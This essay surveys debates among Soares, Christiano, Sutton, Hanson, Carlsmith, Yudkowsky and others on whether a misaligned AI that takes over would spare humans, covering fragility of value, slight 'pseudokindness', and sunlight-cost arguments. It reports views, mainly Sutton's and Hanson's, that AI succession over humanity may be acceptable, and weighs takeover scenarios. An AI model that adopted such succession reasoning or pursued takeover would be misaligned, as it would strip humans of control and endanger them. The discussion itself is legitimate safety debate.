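In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares cited Richard Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson as people who assume that whatever a smart AI decides to do will be good. Christiano thought Soares had misunderstood them. Soares asked for a better account of their view, and Christiano wrote one, though he himself thinks people should strongly avoid an AI takeover.

In Christiano's paraphrase, humans and AIs probably want different things, and it would be better from a human point of view if humans got their way. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for this or keep AIs as slaves forever, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from past changes in values that our ancestors might have wanted to prevent. A sterile universe of paperclips is also unrealistic. An AI's desires will be strange, but they will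 come from the same sort of messy selection process as ours, so they may be no emptier than ours would look to an outsider. These arguments don't require the AI to be cosmopolitan.

Sutton's statements partly fit this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first", and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants. When Patel suggested giving AIs prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on, which suggests he doesn't think that all smart minds converge on cosmopolitan value.

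But Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable because nobody speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. He then takes "the point of view of the universe" and calls the arrival of designed minds its fourth great stage, after dust and stars, then planets, then life. Soares's criticism applies well here, because the universe has no point of view from which to call anything great. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton answered mainly that most people have little control over the future anyway and that the present is not very good. He did agree that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that it might not be so bad if AIs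 killed everyone.

Hanson goes further than the paraphrase. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he says that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and argues that for humans this has long been mostly culture. He says developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value love, laughter, art, law and liberty, and that these AIs will pass them on to the AIs they help build. So he claims that AI values will be recognisably human, at least at first, and not merely that alien values might be fine. In a 2012 comment he had already treated the fear of AI as a conflict between generations, writing that faster change gives older people more reason to dislike the values of younger, more powerful ones.

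In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith argues that Hanson gives too little support for his claim that AIs will be similar to us. He says that training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that it will have human-like values, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AIs have most of the power. He takes Hanson's argument from past changes in values more seriously. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad that nobody arranged for a different one to exist instead. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't prevented their existence, but we would still have been wrong to allow it.

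A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us if they thought it through. Perhaps Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery was wrong. If so, locking in his values would have been a mistake by his own standards, but his example doesn't support accepting just any successor. But Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our own successors. Carlsmith can't see why that would be a reason to accept such successors. He still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and he thinks Hanson is right to point out that worries about AI lead toward such control.

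Soares accepted Christiano's paraphrase as a fair summary and said that the argument from reversed positions was partly new to him. He added that he meant the puppet-shows as a direct answer to the claim that strange goals needn't be sterile. Christiano replied that the story's force comes instead from how silly the puppets sound and from the AI killing everyone along the way. This is a good criticism, because if the AI had left the Earth alone and built something in distant galaxies that humans couldn't understand, it would be much harder to say whether anything had gone wrong.

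The supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprint the parable, with titanium cubes in place of squiggles, and add a more general argument. Most possible minds don't hold cosmopolitan values, and such a mind will prevent other civilisations from arising if it wants resources. People who want a diverse universe therefore can't hand all of it to the first such mind they build. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem a cosmic paradox of tolerance. They would allow some minds with no interest in diversity to exist one day, with suitable guardrails. They also reject the choice between enslaving AIs and surrendering to them, since people could wait until they know how to build minds that would be good company. According to Christiano, Sutton expects that in practice people would attempt a slave society rather than wait.

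### How fragile the value is

Soares needs the premise that value is fragile to get from "the AI's values will differ from ours" to "its future will be worth almost nothing". Carlsmith has tried to state this premise more exactly. In his version, if two agents' values still differ slightly after each has thought them through, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will be worth little to the other. This is separate from the question of whether reflection would bring the two agents together. Many different minds might reach the same values in the end, and those that fell slightly short might still produce a worthless future.

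Carlsmith thinks the usual example of a paperclip maker is misleading. Paperclips are very different from what humans value, so even an AI that pursued them only mildly would produce little that people want. An AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly wrong idea of each would, in ordinary situations, behave much like an AI that had the right ideas. Their behaviour would differ greatly only if they searched through extreme possibilities, where a small error in the goal can decide the result. Carlsmith therefore suspects that fragility requires some degree of extreme optimisation, and he considers it an open question how much. It is also unclear whether a powerful AI has to optimise in this way.

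Having several AIs with different goals may not help. If one makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the universe is more varied but no better for anyone who wanted something else. Carlsmith hasn't found a convincing account of why a balance of power would produce healthier results, though many people expect it to.

If human value is so fragile that small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to another. In being nearly certain about humans with an aligned superintelligence, Soares assumes that people would ideally want something in common, or at least that what they want could be combined without losing much.

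Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat the question mathematically. In their model, idealised training guarantees that an agent's values pass some test of closeness to human values, and the agent then optimises the world. They call its values η-catastrophic if, as its power grows without limit, the expected amount of human value is sure to fall below a chosen level η. For several such tests, they work out how accurate the test can be, and what human values must be like, for an agent with catastrophic values to pass and be deployed. An imperfect copy of human values is therefore catastrophic only under certain conditions. Because training alone may not screen out dangerous agents, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of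 always taking the highest-scoring one.

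## Whether an AI might care about humans a little

An AI with neither human niceness nor cosmopolitan values might still leave people alive if it cared about them very slightly. Paul Christiano, who accepts that cosmopolitan values don't arise by default, argued for this possibility in his 2023 exchange with Soares. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought that allowing a takeover would probably be a mistake even if those people survived. But he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were too confident that everyone would die.

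### How much a trillionth would be

For lack of a better word, Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist. Soares thought the word had too many other connotations and called the trait pseudokindness. An agent's pseudokindness is the share of its resources it would use to give existing weak agents what they want. Creatures the agent might prefer to create don't count, and neither do creatures strong enough to bargain with it. Christiano treats trade with distant civilisations as a separate reason for sparing humans.

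The dispute is over tiny shares of resources. Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species. An AI could control far more, which would make a trillionth much larger. If it captured all of the Sun's light, a trillionth would come to about 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body uses. If it controlled 10²⁰ stars, a trillionth would be 100 million stars. Soares accepted that a trillionth, used in exactly the right way, would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

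The share has to cover what the AI would lose by sparing people. Soares discussed those losses earlier in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that is indifferent to humans. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel, or enclose the Sun and let the Earth freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, since they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Soares wrote that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow.

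Christiano answered in the comments that all this would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He said that sparing humans would mainly slow the AI's growth while it kept the Earth habitable, and he guessed at a delay of about a month. If the AI had ten billion years to gather resources, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time. Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, added that the AI would have enough resources to provide several superintelligent guards for every human, which deals with the worry about rivals.

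If the AI would give up this little, a slight preference for or against human survival outweighs the loss. Soares didn't want to argue about slight preferences under that post, which he wrote for people who couldn't see why an indifferent AI would be dangerous. But he said that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI reflects and gains great power, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

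Christiano's 50% estimate comes mostly from other dangers. AIs at war with one another might seize everything within reach, because a few days' lead can decide a war. A fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or carry out threats to make them back down. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

### The one known case

Christiano's evidence is that humans show this trait. They care a little about actual cows getting what cows want, although they kill cows when they benefit from it. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents in general. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's share would be below a trillionth, which is more than a million times smaller than his estimate for humans, the only intelligent species anyone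 has observed.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives some kindness many chances to be among them. Suppose an AI has a thousand independent drives of equal weight, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and that drive would direct a thousandth of the AI's resources. This calculation is less useful the more the drives depend on one another.

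Such small amounts of kindness use almost no resources, so Christiano sees almost no selection against them. One might also expect some kindness from a language model in particular, because it learns by imitating people, many of them kind, and developers then reward it for treating users well.

In a later LessWrong discussion, Eli Tyre doubted the point about selection. If AIs build new AIs and compete for resources over many generations, a slight concern for humans could disappear before they learn to cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a patient AI could pursue power first and be kind afterwards, so its kindness wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. But he granted that in an all-out race the oceans might boil, and an AI devoting only a billionth of its resources to humans might then be unable to shelter them.

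The human example is also less reassuring than it looks, because someone can sincerely wish a species well and not care whether it continues. One commenter hated factory farming enough to spend a large part of their own resources on ending it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. This doesn't strictly refute Christiano, who is talking about animals that already exist.

### Yudkowsky's list of accidents

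Another objection is that Christiano is like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole, since every species may think its own quirks are common. Christiano agreed that the objection would be fair if he had predicted that AIs will like art, because humans only ask about art because they like it. But he replied that any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has a reason to ask whether the AI will kill it. Soares thought the objection still worked against the more detailed prediction that the AI will do right by people in an intuitively reasonable way.

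Yudkowsky explains at greater length why human kindness is unusual, listing about ten accidents of human history by Christiano's count. In his account, early humans needed to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship. Their neighbours were usually their allies, and they used empathy to predict one another. Religion and the belief in objective morality also encouraged kindness, for reasons that might not apply elsewhere. Christiano's impression was that Yudkowsky would give aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and current kinds of AI roughly no chance.

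Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some things of their own that do the same. When a trait is the sum of many independent influences, they tend to average out, so extreme cases are rarer. With ten equal influences, the spread relative to the average is about a third (1/√10) of what it would be with one. This argument assumes that the influences add up. If kindness needed all ten at once, a longer list would make it rarer, but Christiano objects that Yudkowsky gives no reason to think it does.

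He found one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. Evolution mostly shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued as they grew smarter, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano doubted that this matters unless kindness is a disadvantage in training, but agreed that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its training punishes kindness for long enough. This concession has become more important since 2023 because developers now train AIs more by reward on difficult tasks, where consideration for others may sometimes get in the way.

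### What people want, and who decides

Soares's main reply was that an AI could "satisfy the preferences" of humans in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. It might grant wishes without safeguards, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. It might go by what people say they want, or by how they behave, instead of by their coherent extrapolated volition. Even to satisfy a baby's preferences, an AI would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out which reading humans would choose, but he doubts that it would care about that reading.

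He also doubted that humans are pseudokind even to a millionth. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would sooner teach it about friendship than serve its existing desires. So the weaker party may not be safe even if satisfying it would take few resources, because the stronger one can often find a use for them that it likes better.

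Christiano answered that ordinary people consult those they are trying to help, and try something else if the help is unwelcome. Some utilitarians might, without thinking it through, "help" people in a way that most of the recipients would consider as bad as murder, but he considers this unusual. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave the species a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will transform their society in some way as bad as death. Christiano finds the second prediction implausible, because respecting what others want usually includes leaving them some control over their own lives, and nobody needs a full theory of their extrapolated wishes to avoid killing them.

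Soares replied that the harm might come gradually. The aliens could agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager might permanently commit to a foolish philosophy if given the power. A commenter asked why a helper with this worry wouldn't just leave the aliens alone. Vladimir Nesov suggested non-interference as a first approximation to pseudokindness, where the weaker party also gets some resources to run its own affairs.

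Christiano seems to have the better argument about killing. The wish not to die is among the easiest human preferences to notice, and most of the readings Soares lists would include it. Soares said the conversation had made him more inclined to think a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought the argument that concern for existing agents is a common result of random drives might deserve a probability of at least one in a thousand, but he hadn't settled on a view.

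Soares and Christiano's remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as death. Soares thinks an AI kills someone if it destroys their body but stores a record of their brain, even if it later runs that record in a simulation or sells it to aliens. He thinks most people would agree. Christiano agreed that the distinction matters if the AI's kindness is a trillionth, but he doesn't think people's bodies have to die if it is a billionth.

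### Whether the concern would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that concern for existing weak agents is too confused an idea to survive reflection. He thinks he might stop giving special weight to beings who happened to be alive in 2022, compared with others who could exist instead. An AI that began with some regard for humans might direct it at an idealised human, which Habryka wouldn't recognise as human. He compared this to a person from an earlier age who is shocked that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those generations do nothing because they no longer think in terms of gods, not because they became cruel.

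Christiano said this is first a prediction about people, and he doesn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had long enough to think. Greenblatt took Habryka to mean that humans, on reflection, would cause human extinction and use the resources for something else, and Greenblatt found that very unlikely. He would accept deleting copies of himself for a good enough purpose, but he would probably keep alive anyone who didn't want to die.

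Habryka said Greenblatt had missed the point. He expects each mind to approve of where its own reflection leads, but he doesn't expect to approve of where an AI's reflection leads, or even where many other people's reflection leads. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and steer away from it. Habryka answered that the result would horrify us, not the AI. He already has this reaction to some people who have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter.

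His comparison with gods has a weakness. People stopped serving the gods because they concluded that gods didn't exist, whereas humans would still exist and be asking to live. The comparison holds only if the idea of an "agent" or a "preference" turns out to be as mistaken as the idea of a "god". Habryka thinks something like that could happen, but he doesn't show that it is likely.

### Slight cruelty

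A commenter on the exchange asked why an AI that might have a trillionth of kindness couldn't equally have a trillionth of something worse, such as enjoyment of its enemies' suffering or of arbitrary power over others. From a selfish point of view, the commenter thought they might prefer a quick death to whatever an AI with all these drives would do with humanity. They also worried that readers would take Christiano to be offering a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia, which might sound better than dying of old age while the world holds AI back.

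Christiano had already said that he was disputing only complete indifference, and that his 50% included AIs with preferences hostile to human survival. He also thinks an AI is much less likely to be spiteful than a person. Evolution could reward spite, but he sees little that an AI would gain from it in training, and he expects any threats it made to be a means to some other goal. The distinction is reasonable, though training that sets AIs against one another could weaken it, as the commenter noted. Training AIs to imitate human writing is also a problem, because that writing contains cruelty as well as kindness.

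The 2026 post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* prompted a related debate about what powerful people would do with the universe after long reflection. It argues that even a vengeful ruler would seldom create trillions of new people to torture, since he could keep his actual enemies on the old Earth and torture them there. Critics in the comments replied that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake and might still endorse this after reflection. Even if the post is right about the rest of the universe, the enemies on the old Earth would still suffer, and humans would be in their position if an AI were slightly cruel.

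### A little sunlight

In 2024, Yudkowsky returned to what an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. Some people say that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will have no use for our part of it. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the light if it left a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't necessarily send you $77 just because he is rich.

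Trade wouldn't change this, because an AI could get what humans offer on better terms elsewhere, just as a rich man can buy a biscuit from somebody who charges less. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything, but the weaker party's work may still be worth less than the land and sunlight that party uses. Horses could still work after people had cars, but people sent them to glue factories.

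The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI that had one star and devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness therefore couldn't spare enough light for the hole, though it could keep people alive in some other way that used less energy. Yudkowsky similarly points out that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

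In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, several people complained that none of this answers Christiano. Arnault does give to charity, and one commenter put his donations at around $100 million. Another thought a fairer comparison would be the founder of a small company that made $77 a year. In this version, Arnault takes over the company and builds it into a business making $170 billion, and the founder asks for the original $77 as a pension, which a real person would probably agree to. Others replied that an AI might spend its charity on something other than humans, or might care enough to pay a dollar for our survival but no more, when air and food had come to cost much more than that.

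Yudkowsky had already said that he was refuting only the argument from the size of the Solar System, and that whether an AI could come to care about humans was a longer dispute. Within those limits he is right, but he also makes a point that bears on Christiano's view. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI with billions of random preferences might likewise share none of ours. Christiano would presumably answer that humans aren't a random item to an AI that they built and that learned from their writing.

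### The book and later replies

Yudkowsky and Soares took up that answer in 2025, in the supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" from its training text, because acquiring preferences from whatever one hears about looks to them like a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if an AI did, they expect its other preferences to distort this one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still want to give anaesthetics to animals that larvae are eating alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too.

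They list ways the preference could go wrong even without distortion. The AI might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might move human minds into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system would become its permanent dictator. They present these as examples, not predictions. The examples show that slight care can end badly but not how often it would, and in several of them people survive.

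They concede more about human data than Soares did in 2022. In the supplement *If AIs are trained on human data…*, they agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say it doesn't help much. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling, which makes success astronomically more likely but still hopelessly unlikely. The comparison assumes the chance was astronomically small to begin with, which Christiano denies.

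They also extend the argument that humans would compete with something better for the same resources. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* criticises the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to build an AI devoted to truth and curiosity, in the hope that it will keep humans because they are interesting. An AI that wanted interesting things could probably make more interesting ones out of the same matter. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects humans to be useful, but it works less well against pseudokindness, since an AI that cares about what existing people want can't satisfy them by replacing them.

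In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that humans might survive but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a warning shouted to a friend who is about to drink poison, and say the warning is good advice even if a doctor might conceivably save him.

Greenblatt gave a different estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in autumn 2025. He expects that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that even a selfish superintelligence could gain more by taxing human output than by destroying it, so people might survive for reasons other than kindness. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.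 He also doubts that moving one's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90% to 10% should change much in practice.
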